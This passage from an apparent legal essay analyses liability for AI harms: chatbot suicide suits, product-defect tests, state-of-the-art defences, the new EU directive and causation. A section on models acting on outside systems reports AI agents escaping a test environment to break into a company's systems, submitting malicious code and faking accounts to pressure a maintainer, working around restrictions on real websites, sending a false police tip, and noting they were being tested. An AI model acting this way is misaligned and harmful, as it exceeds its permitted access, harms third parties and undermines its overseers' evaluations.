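The *Garcia* ruling is the most useful of these to other claimants. The judge held that releasing the chatbot created a foreseeable risk, which was enough for a duty of care under Florida law. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. But she assumed the mother's allegations were true, and because the case settled, no jury decided whether the company had been careless. According to Ramakrishnan, the settlement also covered four related cases.

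In *Raine*, the parents allege that OpenAI moved up GPT-4o's launch to beat a Google announcement by one day, squeezing months of planned safety testing into a week, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, overruled staff who wanted more time. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm but never ended the conversations. The monitoring allegation may be more damaging, because it concerns what the company knew about this user. OpenAI answers that it tested the model thoroughly, that the model passed its mental-health tests and that the boy had been ill before he used ChatGPT.

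Many of the private cases are now part of a coordinated proceeding in California. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the claimants' lawyers expect the four October suits to join it. One of those suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three of the boy's sessions with ChatGPT. Few earlier negligence cases had such a complete record of what a product told its user, though a jury must still decide what effect the conversations had.

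The states mainly claim that OpenAI misled parents and the public about safety, so they may be able to win without proving negligence. But they also allege that whistleblowers had warned the company about inadequate testing. If the states prove this, private claimants could use the same evidence to show that OpenAI knew of the problem. Florida had brought a similar suit in June.

The university shooting in April 2025 raises a harder question about duty because the victims were not ChatGPT's users. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), California's highest court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect anyone a patient seriously threatens. A Florida appeals court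 refused to follow that rule in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), partly because psychiatrists cannot reliably predict violence.

OpenAI can cite *Boynton* and add that it is not a therapist. The claimant's best answer is that she is complaining about the model's encouragement as well as OpenAI's silence. If the logs show that the model helped the gunman or urged him on, OpenAI's own product contributed to the danger. OpenAI's argument is much stronger if they show only innocent questions.

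### Models that acted on outside systems

Several times in 2026, AI models harmed or interfered with organisations that had never agreed to deal with them. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* alleges that hundreds of agents took part and that OpenAI did not notice for days.

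That incident makes it foreseeable that an agent under test may get onto the internet and attack a third party. The next developer to run such a test should expect to explain how it isolated the agents and who was watching them. An alarm that goes off within minutes is a separate precaution from a secure test environment, and it helps even when an agent escapes in an entirely new way.

In another July test, described in the UK AI Security Institute's October report *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute, which had enabled internet access and disabled the model's cyber safeguards, found no resulting harm. When it replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person.

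A tester who gives an agent a similar task can no longer rely on telling it to leave real people alone. Reasonable care would probably require a technical barrier, such as blocking the agent's access to outside websites. Newer Claude models attacked less often, which suggests that better training also helps. They also wrote more often that they were being tested, so their good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how they would behave elsewhere.

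On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some US government sites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, a smaller model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, who marked it as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the incident.

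These disclosures make it harder for a company to defend itself by saying that it assumed only the most powerful models behave this way, or that it trusted a restriction without checking what its agents do when they encounter it. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and a claimant could cite that decision as evidence that a rival could have done the same. The argument works less well against a deployer whose agent books flights, because the agent needs the internet to do its job. That company could still limit the sites the agent may visit and have someone review its actions every day.

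Many victims of such incidents would struggle to recover damages. If an agent repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging anything, the company may still spend a lot of money finding out what happened. Ramakrishnan thinks existing tort law offers no compensation for that expense, and suggests borrowing from the federal computer-crime statute to create a duty.

The complaint of 12 November avoids this problem by seeking a court order instead of damages. Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law. The groups allege that the companies know they cannot reliably control their models, and quote executives' warnings that AI could destroy civilisation or humanity. They also quote Anthropic's statement to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic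 AI incident.

The executives' warnings show that the companies took the danger seriously, but not what a company should have done differently on a given day. The incident reports are much better evidence of that. The statement about insurance also helps, because it suggests that Anthropic knew its victims might never receive full compensation. A judge who agreed with the groups would still have to write an order that the companies could follow, such as one to keep agents off the live internet during dangerous tests. An order to "make your models safe" would be too vague.

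## Product liability, safer designs and the state-of-the-art defence

Someone injured by an AI product may do better to argue that the product was defective than that the company was negligent. In a strict product liability claim, the claimant has to prove that a defect caused the injury, but not that the developer was careless. Much of the argument is usually about whether a safer design was possible, so a rival's safer model can matter more than in a negligence claim.

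A product can be defective because the maker built one item badly, gave inadequate warnings or chose a dangerous design. Complaints about AI mostly concern warnings and design, since customers generally use the same model.

### Two tests for a defective design

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in normal or foreseeable use. In *Ortiz v. Daimler Truck North America LLC* (2025), the California Court of Appeal explained that this test is for products that people can judge from everyday experience. A chatbot that urges a child towards suicide probably fails the test, and a jury doesn't need expert testimony to understand why. But most people have no firm expectation of how often a medical model should miss a rare disease.

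Demonstrations also take time to affect the test's outcome, because consumers have to hear about a safety feature before they can expect it. In an Arizona case about a Toyota without a lane departure warning, an appeal court thought in 2024 drivers did not yet know these systems well enough to expect one.

The risk-utility test, which some courts call risk-benefit, is close to the Hand formula. It treats a design as defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. The Arizona Supreme Court's decision in the same case, *Maywald v. Toyota Motor Corporation* (Beene, 2026), lists seven factors for this comparison. They include how useful the product is, how likely and serious an injury would be, whether safer products could meet the same need, and whether the maker could remove the danger without making the product much less useful or too expensive.

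California's version favours claimants more than most. Once they prove the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The jury also judges the design "through hindsight", as in the rule Ben-Shahar analysed.

Section 2(b) of the American Law Institute's Third Restatement on products liability (1998) is stricter. The claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Many states require this proof, while others treat an alternative design as one factor among several. The claimant does not have to build a prototype if an expert can explain how the safer design would have worked.

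Testing an alternative design may be easier with AI than with cars. If the company kept a log of the conversation, an expert could replay it 1,000 times on the original model and 1,000 times with a safeguard switched on. If the original gave a dangerous reply in 300 runs and the version with the safeguard did so in five, that would be good evidence that the safeguard works. The expert would still have to show that it did not make the model's answers to other users much worse.

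### Three meanings of "state of the art"

Makers often defend a design by calling it state of the art. Depending on the court or statute, the term can mean the usual practice in the trade, the safest technology that was feasible, or the limit of scientific knowledge.

Imagine a companion chatbot whose safeguards wear off in very long conversations. In January 2025 a university team publishes a paper showing that chatbots of this kind have the weakness. In September 2025 a competitor starts selling one with a cheap and effective fix, and by June 2026 most of the industry has copied it. The maker of the original chatbot never changes its design. Whether it can use the defence depends on when it sold the chatbot and on what the phrase means:

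| Meaning | Sold in March 2025 | Sold in December 2025 | Sold in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | Defence succeeds | Defence succeeds | Defence fails |
| Safest feasible technology | Defence succeeds | Defence fails | Defence fails |
| Limit of scientific knowledge | Defence fails | Defence fails | Defence fails |

In March 2025 nobody could fix the weakness, but the maker could have warned users or kept children off the service. A maker therefore loses the defence that it didn't know about a weakness before it loses the defence that no fix was feasible.

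American state statutes use the phrase in all three ways:

| State | Effect of the statute | Closest meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | Presumes that a design is not defective if it met prevailing standards or the state of the art | Usual practice is enough |
| Colorado | Presumes that a product is not defective if it met the state of the art, "as distinguished from industry standards" | Safest feasible technology |
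| Arizona | Gives a defence if the design matched knowledge that existed and was reasonably feasible to use | Safest feasible technology |
| New Jersey | Generally protects the maker if no practical and feasible alternative design existed | Safest feasible technology |
| Missouri | Gives a defence to strict liability claims over missing warnings if nobody could reasonably have discovered the danger | Limit of knowledge |

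A company that sells the same chatbot nationwide could therefore have a good defence in Kentucky and a poor one in Colorado. Most of these rules protect a maker only if it proves what the state of the art was on a particular date, so makers need the same dated records of AI capabilities as claimants do. Citing a published AI standard may not be enough, since Hurwitz and Lu found that courts rarely treat a standard as decisive.

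### Vehicles sold without automatic braking

The closest precedents for AI concern cars and trucks whose makers left out a safety system that was already on the market. In 2015 a Jeep Grand Cherokee ran into Melissa Varela's stopped car, injuring her and killing her four-year-old daughter. The Jeep lacked automatic emergency braking, which was standard on more expensive versions, according to AZAPP Blog's *Varela v. FCA US LLC* (2022). Insurance Journal (2022) put the system's cost to carmakers at about $100 and quoted a lawyer who complained that FCA bundled it with a moonroof and leather seats. FCA answered that the technology was promising but could not prevent every crash.

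In *Varela v. FCA US LLC* (2022), the Arizona Supreme Court allowed the claim to proceed because federal regulators had no settled policy that conflicted with it. The court did not decide whether the Jeep was defective.

*Ortiz* went a little further. In June 2020 a Daimler truck hit Lupe Ortiz's car at a red light at more than 55 miles an hour, killing her and her passenger. Daimler sold a system that could have warned the driver and then stopped the truck automatically. Federal safety investigators had urged Daimler in 2015 to make collision warnings standard, and in March 2018 Daimler announced that the system would be standard on this model. Customers could still opt out, however, and the dealership had ordered this truck without it. The system's list price was $4,324, though a witness said the actual charge was a little over $2,000.

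The trial judge dismissed the case against Daimler because an attentive driver would have braked. The California Court of Appeal reversed, holding that an accident can have more than one legal cause and that careless driving is foreseeable. It also refused to exempt collision-avoidance systems from the ordinary duty of care, since an exemption would protect makers even if a system were cheap, practical and plainly effective. Bowman and Brooke's *California Court of Appeal Rules Against Manufacturer on ADAS Claim* (2025) notes that the court did not decide whether Daimler had been careless or the truck was defective.

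An AI developer that offers a safety filter but lets customers switch it off is in Daimler's position. After *Ortiz*, a developer in California can't assume that the customer's choice relieves it of responsibility, especially when the person hurt is a stranger who had no say in that choice.

The National Association of Manufacturers (2025) objected that makers might respond by selling only premium models, which many buyers could not afford, or by not inventing new safety features. The International Center for Law & Economics complained that the decision allows liability without a defect. The manufacturers' objection is a good reason for a jury to consider price when deciding whether leaving the system out was careless. It is a weaker reason to give makers complete immunity, since some safety features are very cheap. But without immunity, a maker has to pay for a trial even if it expects to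 win.

Other courts have sided with manufacturers. In *Berkoski v. Honda* (2025), a New Jersey appeals court held that a 2016 Honda was not defective just because it lacked lane-warning and lane-keeping systems. According to the passage quoted by Duane Morris, these systems might have helped the driver, but consumers still expected to steer the car themselves.

In *Maywald*, the driver of a 2019 Toyota 4Runner fell asleep, crossed the centre line and seriously injured Shawn Maywald. Toyota did not offer a lane departure warning on that model, even as an option. Beene held that the claimants had to prove separately that the car was defective and that the defect made it unreasonably dangerous. They failed to prove a defect because the car was safe for a driver who was awake. Their negligence claim also failed, because a claim for negligent design in Arizona requires a defect too.

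The court also criticised the appeal court's comparison. It said a jury should weigh the risks and benefits of the car Toyota sold, rather than compare it with a hypothetical 4Runner that had the warning system. Evidence about a safer design "may inform that inquiry, but it cannot supplant it." The court thought that manufacturers would otherwise have to include every feasible safety feature, which would make many products too expensive.

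Beene distinguished *Ortiz*, correctly noting that it had not decided the question of defect. But the two courts also seem to disagree about human error. The California judges treated a driver's lapse as something a manufacturer should plan for, while the Arizona judges treated it as a departure from normal use.

*Maywald* will help an AI developer most when its model merely failed to prevent harm. If a writing assistant has no feature for noticing that a user is in distress, its developer can argue that it is safe for ordinary writing, as the 4Runner was safe for ordinary driving. The argument is much weaker for a chatbot that encourages a suicide, because the chatbot's output is part of the danger and confiding in it may well be normal use.

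In June 2026 a jury found that a Daimler truck was not defective for lacking a driver-assistance system, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon, which represented Daimler (*Shook Secures Trial Victory for Daimler Truck North America in Novel Case*, 2026). The claimants had asked for $60 million. Daimler had argued that automatic braking would not have prevented the collision. Navistar settled a similar case, according to Land Line's *Navistar settles crash lawsuit blaming lack of optional safety features*.

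A safety system can also create new dangers, and Perry thinks courts should count these against it. The American road-safety regulator NHTSA has investigated reports that emergency-braking systems on Freightliner and Western Star trucks from 2017 to 2022 braked suddenly when nothing was in the way.

The 2025 Tesla trial concerned a driver-assistance system installed in the car. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the driver ran a stop sign while looking for his dropped phone, but the jury held Tesla partly responsible. Punitive damages made up $200 million of the $242 million award. A maker may therefore face less risk if it leaves a feature out than if it sells one that drivers trust too much, which is an awkward incentive if even an imperfect feature saves lives.

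### When a rival's safer model proves an alternative design

As in a negligence claim, a competitor's product can show what was feasible, but only if it is a realistic alternative to the product that caused the injury.

A tutoring chatbot for ten-year-olds that refuses to discuss medicines is very safe, but it is no alternative to a model that helps nurses check doses. Similarly, a small model may be harmless only because it can't do much.

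A safer model can also be less useful. Suppose that in every million health conversations, the defendant's model gives dangerous advice 20 times and refuses 5,000 harmless questions, while a rival's model gives dangerous advice 10 times and refuses 50,000 harmless questions. Switching to the rival's design would avoid 10 dangerous answers per million conversations but lose 45,000 useful ones. Some people who got no answer might also come to harm, so the lower rate of dangerous advice does not by itself show that the rival's design is better overall.

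Cost raises a similar problem if the rival's model is ten times as expensive to run. The rival's model shows that the result was possible, but if the method was secret, the defendant may not have known how to achieve it. The claimant's expert would then need to describe a published method, or one that competent engineers could have worked out by that date.

The safer model may be one that the defendant owns but does not sell. The best authority on this is a case about medicine. Patients who had taken an HIV drug made by Gilead claimed that the company had delayed a safer one to protect its profits. They conceded that the older drug was not defective, according to Knobbe Martens' *No Duty to Innovate*, but a Californian appeal court let their negligence claim go ahead. On 3 August 2026 the California Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to one. Groban (2026), in *Gilead Tenofovir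 Cases*, wrote for the majority that drug makers owe users of a non-defective drug no duty of care when deciding whether and when to sell a safer one.

A user harmed by a chatbot could face the same obstacle if the developer had a safer version it had not yet released. But the ruling may not extend far beyond drugs. Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Rejects a “Duty to Innovate” for Drug Manufacturers* notes that the court relied heavily on the fact that the newer drug had not completed large human trials or received federal approval. An AI developer can often finish testing within weeks and usually needs no approval to release a model.

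The concession about the older drug matters even more, because a user who claims that the released chatbot was itself defective is not asking the court to create a duty to innovate. The laboratory version would be evidence that a safer design was feasible. That evidence is strong if the developer had finished testing the laboratory version and held it back to keep selling the released one, and weak if it was an experiment that nobody had tried on real users.

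### Diamantis's comparison with people and other AIs

Marquette University Law School's *As We Approach our Autonomous Future* asks whether courts will come to see ordinary cars as defective if self-driving cars turn out to be much safer. Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, considers how safe the self-driving car itself has to be. He thinks that comparing AI with people sets too low a bar, since AI should outperform them at many tasks, and that there are often too few AI systems to compare with each other. He would therefore treat an AI as negligent if it caused injuries more often than the combined group of people and AI systems doing the same activity.

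Suppose human drivers have four crashes per million miles and existing self-driving cars have two. A company adds a small new fleet that has three. These invented figures show how the standard would change as self-driving cars spread:

| | Early years | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven by people | 900 million | 200 million |
| Miles driven by existing AIs | 100 million | 800 million |
| Total crashes | 3,800 | 2,400 |
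| Combined rate per million miles | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Is the new fleet negligent at 3.0? | No | Yes |

The standard becomes stricter automatically, so no court has to decide when the technology has matured. Diamantis also argues that it would lead companies to release all the systems that make us safer overall, and only those. That may not hold in the later years. The new fleet would prevent one crash per million miles if it replaced human drivers, but the company might keep it off the road because it would be liable for the crashes the fleet still had.

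The most serious objection is about individual victims. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, Diamantis agreed that a company would escape liability if its self-driving car malfunctioned and killed someone, provided that the AI had fewer accidents than the baseline. The family would then get nothing even if a known bug caused the death and the company could have fixed it for $100, whereas they would probably win under the Hand formula.

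An average can also hide a danger to particular people. A fleet might have few crashes overall but hit cyclists more often than human drivers do. Comparing the fleet with human drivers on collisions with cyclists alone would help, but somebody would have to decide which groups to check.

The liability also changes abruptly at the baseline. In the early years, a fleet that drove 100 million miles at 3.7 crashes per million would owe nothing, while one at 3.9 would pay for all 390 of its crashes. Yet a court often could not tell which of two such fleets was safer. Even a fleet with only 30 crashes in 10 million miles might not be safer than the 3.8 baseline, because an exactly average fleet would do that well by luck about one time in nine.

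The proposal suits driving, where governments already count miles and crashes. It would be hard to apply to a chatbot, since nobody knows how often friends, teachers and strangers worsen a suicidal person's condition.

### Whether software is a product

Product liability applies only if AI counts as a product. American courts have traditionally applied strict liability to physical goods and negligence to services, and software has some features of both. In *Garcia*, the judge let product claims over a chatbot app's design proceed, but the case settled. Epstein Becker Green, an American law firm, expects courts to decide the question feature by feature instead of for all AI at once.

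In *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms*, a 20-year-old woman blamed features such as infinite scroll and autoplay for her addiction and depression. The judge let a jury consider these features as the company's own design choices, and on 25 March 2026 the jury found for her. By contrast, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, filed the same month, treats a chatbot more like a careless professional than a product. In that case, an insurer alleges that ChatGPT practised law without a licence by helping someone conduct a lawsuit. The law firm Epstein Becker Green presents *K.G.M.* as a case about negligent design, so the verdict only indirectly supports holding AI developers strictly liable.

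Congress could settle the question by passing the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let injured people and state attorneys general sue developers in federal court. For design claims, it largely borrows the idea of a reasonable alternative design from section 2(b). It would also stop developers from using their terms of service to avoid liability. If Congress does not pass the bill before its session ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

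In Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective goods. It covers a robot that contains AI, but Whittaker reports the UK taskforce's view that software alone is unlikely to count as goods. The Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, has announced a review of the Act that will cover this point. For now, someone injured by a faulty care robot could claim under the Act, but someone injured by the same model through a website would probably have to prove negligence.

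### The new European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) removes this distinction by defining software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs earlier ones. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of personal files. Copying a retailer's customer records does not destroy or corrupt them, so customers whose records are stolen this way will mostly have to rely on data protection law.

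A family has a better claim if it buys a home storage device in January 2027 and criminals use a flaw in the device's software to scramble every file, including the family's photographs. The maker cannot reduce its liability by blaming the criminals or exclude it by contract.

The family must show that the device lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court will consider how people could be expected to use the device, which cybersecurity rules applied and whether the software could learn new behaviour after the sale. A better rival product can help the family show what level of safety people had come to expect, but a device is not defective solely because a better product is on sale or an improved version is released later.

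Once they have a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. It must presume that the product was defective if any of these is true:

- The maker fails to disclose that evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule that was meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use.

The last of these is close to Ramakrishnan's proposal for American courts. A European court must also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions, but they could make a large difference in cases about AI models, because even the developers often cannot explain a particular output.

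A maker remains responsible for a product after the sale for as long as it controls the product, and being able to send software updates counts as control. It usually has a defence if the defect arose after the product went on sale, but not if the defect was caused by software under its control or by its failure to supply an update needed to keep the product safe. So if AI tools make old flaws easier to find, the maker of the storage device has to keep fixing them.

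A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it to others, counts as the manufacturer. A deployer that retrains a general chatbot to give medical advice could therefore take on a developer's liability.

### The development-risk defence

Under Article 11, a maker is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The relevant period includes the time the product was still under the maker's control. If a new AI model could have found the storage device's flaw in June 2027, and the attack came in December, the maker probably can't defend itself by proving that no one could have found the flaw in January.

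EU countries can keep existing laws that deny makers this defence if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it entirely under the old directive. A country can also introduce a new exception to the defence, but the exception must be limited to specific kinds of product, serve the public interest and be proportionate to that aim. A maker could therefore be liable in one EU country and not in another for the same undiscoverable flaw.

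The leading decision on the defence is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). The British statute allowed the defence if a producer of similar products could not have been expected to discover the defect. The Commission argued that this turned strict liability into negligence, because a producer could avoid liability by taking its industry's standard precautions. The court dismissed the case because no British judge had yet read the statute that way, but it interpreted the defence narrowly.

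The state-of-the-art defence is judged against the most advanced knowledge in any field, regardless of what the maker knew or what its industry usually did. If a scanning model on general sale could have found the flaw, the maker of the storage device can't use the defence, even if none of its competitors ran such scans. The maker might have a better chance if only a restricted model could have found the flaw. It would argue that it had no access to the necessary technique, and the family would answer that everyone knew AI could find such flaws. No court appears to have decided this.

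The court added that the knowledge must have been "accessible", but left national courts to decide what that means. Advocate General Tesauro, who had advised the judges, contrasted the accessibility of an American study in an international English-language journal with that of a study an academic in Manchuria published in Chinese in a local journal. That contrast is somewhat weaker now that a company can use AI to search and translate obscure papers cheaply. Courts may therefore start to treat much more published research as accessible.

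The English High Court considered the defence in *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001), a claim by people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. The authorities knew that some blood carried the virus but could not tell which bags. Mr Justice Burton held that the defence covers unknown dangers but not a known danger that nobody can detect in a particular item. If other courts agree, an AI developer that has warned in its own documents that its model sometimes encourages delusions could not use the defence just because it was unable to predict in which conversation this would happen.

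Burton also suggested that unpublished research kept inside one company's laboratory would not be accessible. That seems right for the company's competitors. If one developer privately discovers that a common training method makes chatbots manipulate children, a rival using the same method could not have looked up the result. Publishing a cryptographic hash of the report would not change this, because the hash would not reveal the findings.

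The developer that made the discovery should not get the same protection. A claimant can use only accessible knowledge against a producer, but a company's own test results are plainly accessible to that company. The European court did write that the test is objective and does not depend on what the particular producer knew, and a very literal reading of this might protect the developer. But that reading would let a developer preserve its defence by keeping a dangerous result secret.

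Harder cases involve results that are shared but not published. A developer may share a result with 50 partners under a confidentiality agreement, or a government institute may send it to the companies whose models it tested. The knowledge was accessible to those who received it and probably not to anyone else, so the defence could succeed for one company and fail for another that sold a similar product on the same day. A claimant who suspects that a company received such a report can ask the court to order its disclosure, and if the company fails to hand it over, the court must presume that the product was defective.

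## Proving that the precaution would have prevented the harm

A claimant who has proved a breach must also prove that it caused the harm. Courts normally use the "but for" test, under which the claimant must show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. LawTeacher's *Causation Lecture* gives the example of *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee*, in which a man came to a hospital with stomach pain and vomiting. A doctor told the nurse to send him home, and he died of arsenic poisoning five hours later. The hospital was not liable, because no doctor could have saved him.

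The harm must also come after the breach. In *Davies v Bridgend County Borough Council* (2024), summarised in LawTeacher's *Case Summaries*, Japanese knotweed spread from council land and reduced the value of a neighbour's property. The council was in breach of duty from 2013, but the property had lost value before then, so the UK Supreme Court awarded nothing. If thieves copied a retailer's records in July 2026, the retailer's failure to buy a scan that first went on sale in August did not cause the theft.

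### A 42 percent chance

In this invented example, a retailer carelessly failed to scan checkout software it had written with AI scanning tools, and thieves used a flaw in the software to steal customer records. The scanner on sale at the time had a 60 percent chance of finding the flaw. If it had found the flaw, there was a 70 percent chance that the retailer would have repaired it before the thieves arrived. The scan therefore had a 42 percent chance of preventing the theft (0.6 × 0.7). The customers lose because they must show a chance of more than 50 percent.

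Their lawyer might try to prove each step separately. In the House of Lords' *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), Lord Nicholls quoted an earlier judge's remark that a court deciding what happened in the past treats anything more probable than not as certain. A court that applied this rule to each step would treat it as certain that the scanner would have found the flaw and that the retailer would have repaired it. But the customers have to prove that the scan would have prevented the theft, and on these figures it probably would not have. If proving each step separately were enough, a lawyer could split a story into ten steps, each 60 percent likely, and prove something with a chance of less than 1 percent.

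Small changes to the example can reverse the result:

| Change | Scanner finds the flaw | Retailer repairs it in time | Theft prevented | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 70% | 42% | Fails |
| Better scanner | 80% | 70% | 56% | Succeeds |
| Same scanner, but a careful retailer would have made repairs faster | 60% | 90% | 54% | Succeeds |
| Better scanner, but faster thieves | 80% | 50% | 40% | Fails |

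The retailer can't use its own carelessness to argue that repair was unlikely. Spencer (1998), in *Bolitho v. City and Hackney Health Authority*, explains that after a careless omission, a court asks whether the defendant would have avoided the harm and, if not, whether it should have. The Court of Appeal took the same approach in *Joyce v Merton, Sutton and Wandsworth Health Authority* (1996). If the retailer would have missed 30 percent of its repair deadlines through carelessness, the court should use a careful retailer's record instead of the retailer's own, as in the third row.

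These figures also assume the thieves had no other way in. If there was a 15 percent chance they would have found one, the 56 percent in the second row falls to about 48 percent, and the claim fails again.

### Precautions that prevent less than half of the harm

A precaution can be well worth its cost and still fail this test, because on statistics alone a claimant can win only if the precaution would have cut the risk by more than half. In the earlier Hand formula example, scanning cut a firm's yearly chance of a breach from 3 percent to 2 percent. If a firm that didn't scan is breached, there is only a one in three chance that scanning would have prevented it. A firm could therefore be careless every year without ever having to pay damages.

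Patients face the same problem. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, standard reading missed about 26 of every 100 cancers and AI-supported reading missed about 20. If standard reading missed a woman's cancer, these rates imply roughly a one-in-four chance that AI support would have caught it. She would also have to prove that earlier treatment would have made a difference.

Claimants can avoid this problem with evidence about their own case. Lord Nicholls wrote in *Gregg* that statistics about other patients cannot show how a particular patient would have responded to treatment. An expert cannot go back and treat that patient to find out, but can run the same model on the same code as often as necessary.

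### Running the old model again

According to Mandagere, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement on AI harms suggests filling gaps in the facts with "expert evidence obtained through experimentation". A&O Shearman mentions simulations that compare different inputs or guardrails.

In the retailer's case, an expert would restore the code as it stood before the theft, run the exact version of the model that was on sale then, with the tools and budget such a retailer would have used, and count how often it reported the flaw. The result could differ from the 60 percent figure, which may be an average over many kinds of flaw. If the model finds this flaw in 95 of 100 runs, the chance of preventing the theft rises to about 67 percent. The claim would fail if the model finds it in only five.

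A newer version of the model is a poor substitute for the one available before the theft. It may be more capable, and if its training data include reports of the theft, it may identify the flaw only because of those reports. Developers also retire old models, so the claimant may need a court order to have the earlier version run.

Because a model's output varies from run to run, a few runs prove little. If the model finds the flaw in six of ten runs, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 88 percent. Sixty successes in 100 runs narrow the range to about 50 to 70 percent. The retailer might also have scanned more than once. Two independent scans, each with a 60 percent chance of finding the flaw, would find it 84 percent of the time, but a model that misses a flaw once may well miss it again for the same reason.

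An expert who knows where the flaw is can easily steer the model towards it, so someone who doesn't know should write the prompt and keep the full list of results. If the real flaw came 900th in a list of 1,000 suspected ones, the retailer's staff might not have reached it in time. For a medical scan, the expert should set the software to the sensitivity the hospital would have used.

Conversations are harder to reconstruct. An expert can replay a chatbot user's messages with a safeguard switched on and show that the model would have given a safer reply. But the user might have responded differently to that reply, which would have changed the rest of the conversation. The replay is therefore only weak evidence that the user would have lived. Clyde & Co sees a similar difficulty in claims that a doctor should have used AI, if nobody can reproduce what the AI would have told the doctor.

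### When the records are missing

Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that a model's reasoning may be impossible to recover afterwards, and advises lawyers to act early to preserve logs, metadata and testing records.

If the defendant should have kept those records, an English court can take their absence into account when it weighs the evidence. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), an employer had failed to measure the noise on its ships, which made it difficult to prove how much noise a worker had been exposed to. The Court of Appeal held that a judge should view the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically when the defendant's own breach has made proof difficult. Mandagere reports that the taskforce would apply this principle to a developer that should have recorded a system's inputs, or a professional who should have written down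 why an output seemed reliable.

This principle does not reverse the burden of proof. It also helps a claimant less if the company deleted the claimant's chat logs under a reasonable privacy policy, because the company had no duty to keep them.

### When courts compensate a lost chance

Because a 42 percent chance has some value, the customers might ask for 42 percent of their losses. In *Gregg*, a doctor told Malcolm Gregg that a cancerous lump under his arm was harmless, which delayed his treatment by nine months. Of every 100 patients like him, 42 would have survived for ten years with prompt treatment, but only 25 after the delay. According to Black, in *Ghost of a chance*, the House of Lords rejected his claim by three votes to two.

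Lord Nicholls, dissenting in Gregg v Scott, thought it irrational to compensate a patient who loses a 55 percent chance of recovery but not one who loses a 45 percent chance. Lord Hoffmann replied that the outcome of Gregg's disease had a definite cause, even if doctors could not identify it, and that the burden of proof exists to settle cases where the cause is unknown. This explains why Gregg could not prove his case, but not why a doctor who repeatedly deprives patients of a 45 percent chance of recovery should never pay damages.

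English courts compensate some lost chances, mostly financial ones that depend on what a third party would have done. Suppose a solicitor carelessly fails to suggest AI-assisted document review, which would have found an email with a 42 percent chance of persuading the other side to pay £1 million more. The client has to prove that it would probably have agreed to the review and that the software would probably have found the email. The other side's reaction is a third party's choice, so a court could value the lost chance at £420,000.

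The retailer's repairs are its own conduct, so the all-or-nothing rule applies to them. The customers would have a more interesting argument if the flaw were in free software and the repair depended on outside volunteers. Even then, they would be asking a court to extend the rule to a new kind of case.

American courts are more generous to patients. Simons (2023) reports in *Lost Chance of a Better Medical Outcome* that most courts that have addressed the question award partial damages for a lost chance, though a significant minority refuse. In his example, a late diagnosis raises a patient's risk of death from 30 to 45 percent, and the patient dies. Full damages would be $1 million. Most courts that award partial damages would subtract 30 from 45 and award 15 percent of the full amount, or $150,000.

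Simons thinks this is too little. Of every 45 patients who die after such a delay, 15 die because of it, so he would award a third, or $333,333. His method seems better once the patient has died, because the 55 percent chance of surviving is no longer relevant to what caused the death. If an American court extended the idea to the hacked retailer, a customer who lost $10,000 would receive $4,200.

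### Several possible or combined causes

English courts relaxed the "but for" test in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). The claimants had worked with asbestos for several employers, and it was scientifically impossible to prove whose asbestos had caused the cancer. The House of Lords held that it was enough for an employer's breach to have materially increased the risk. The taskforce suggests that a court might take a similar approach to AI because it is opaque.

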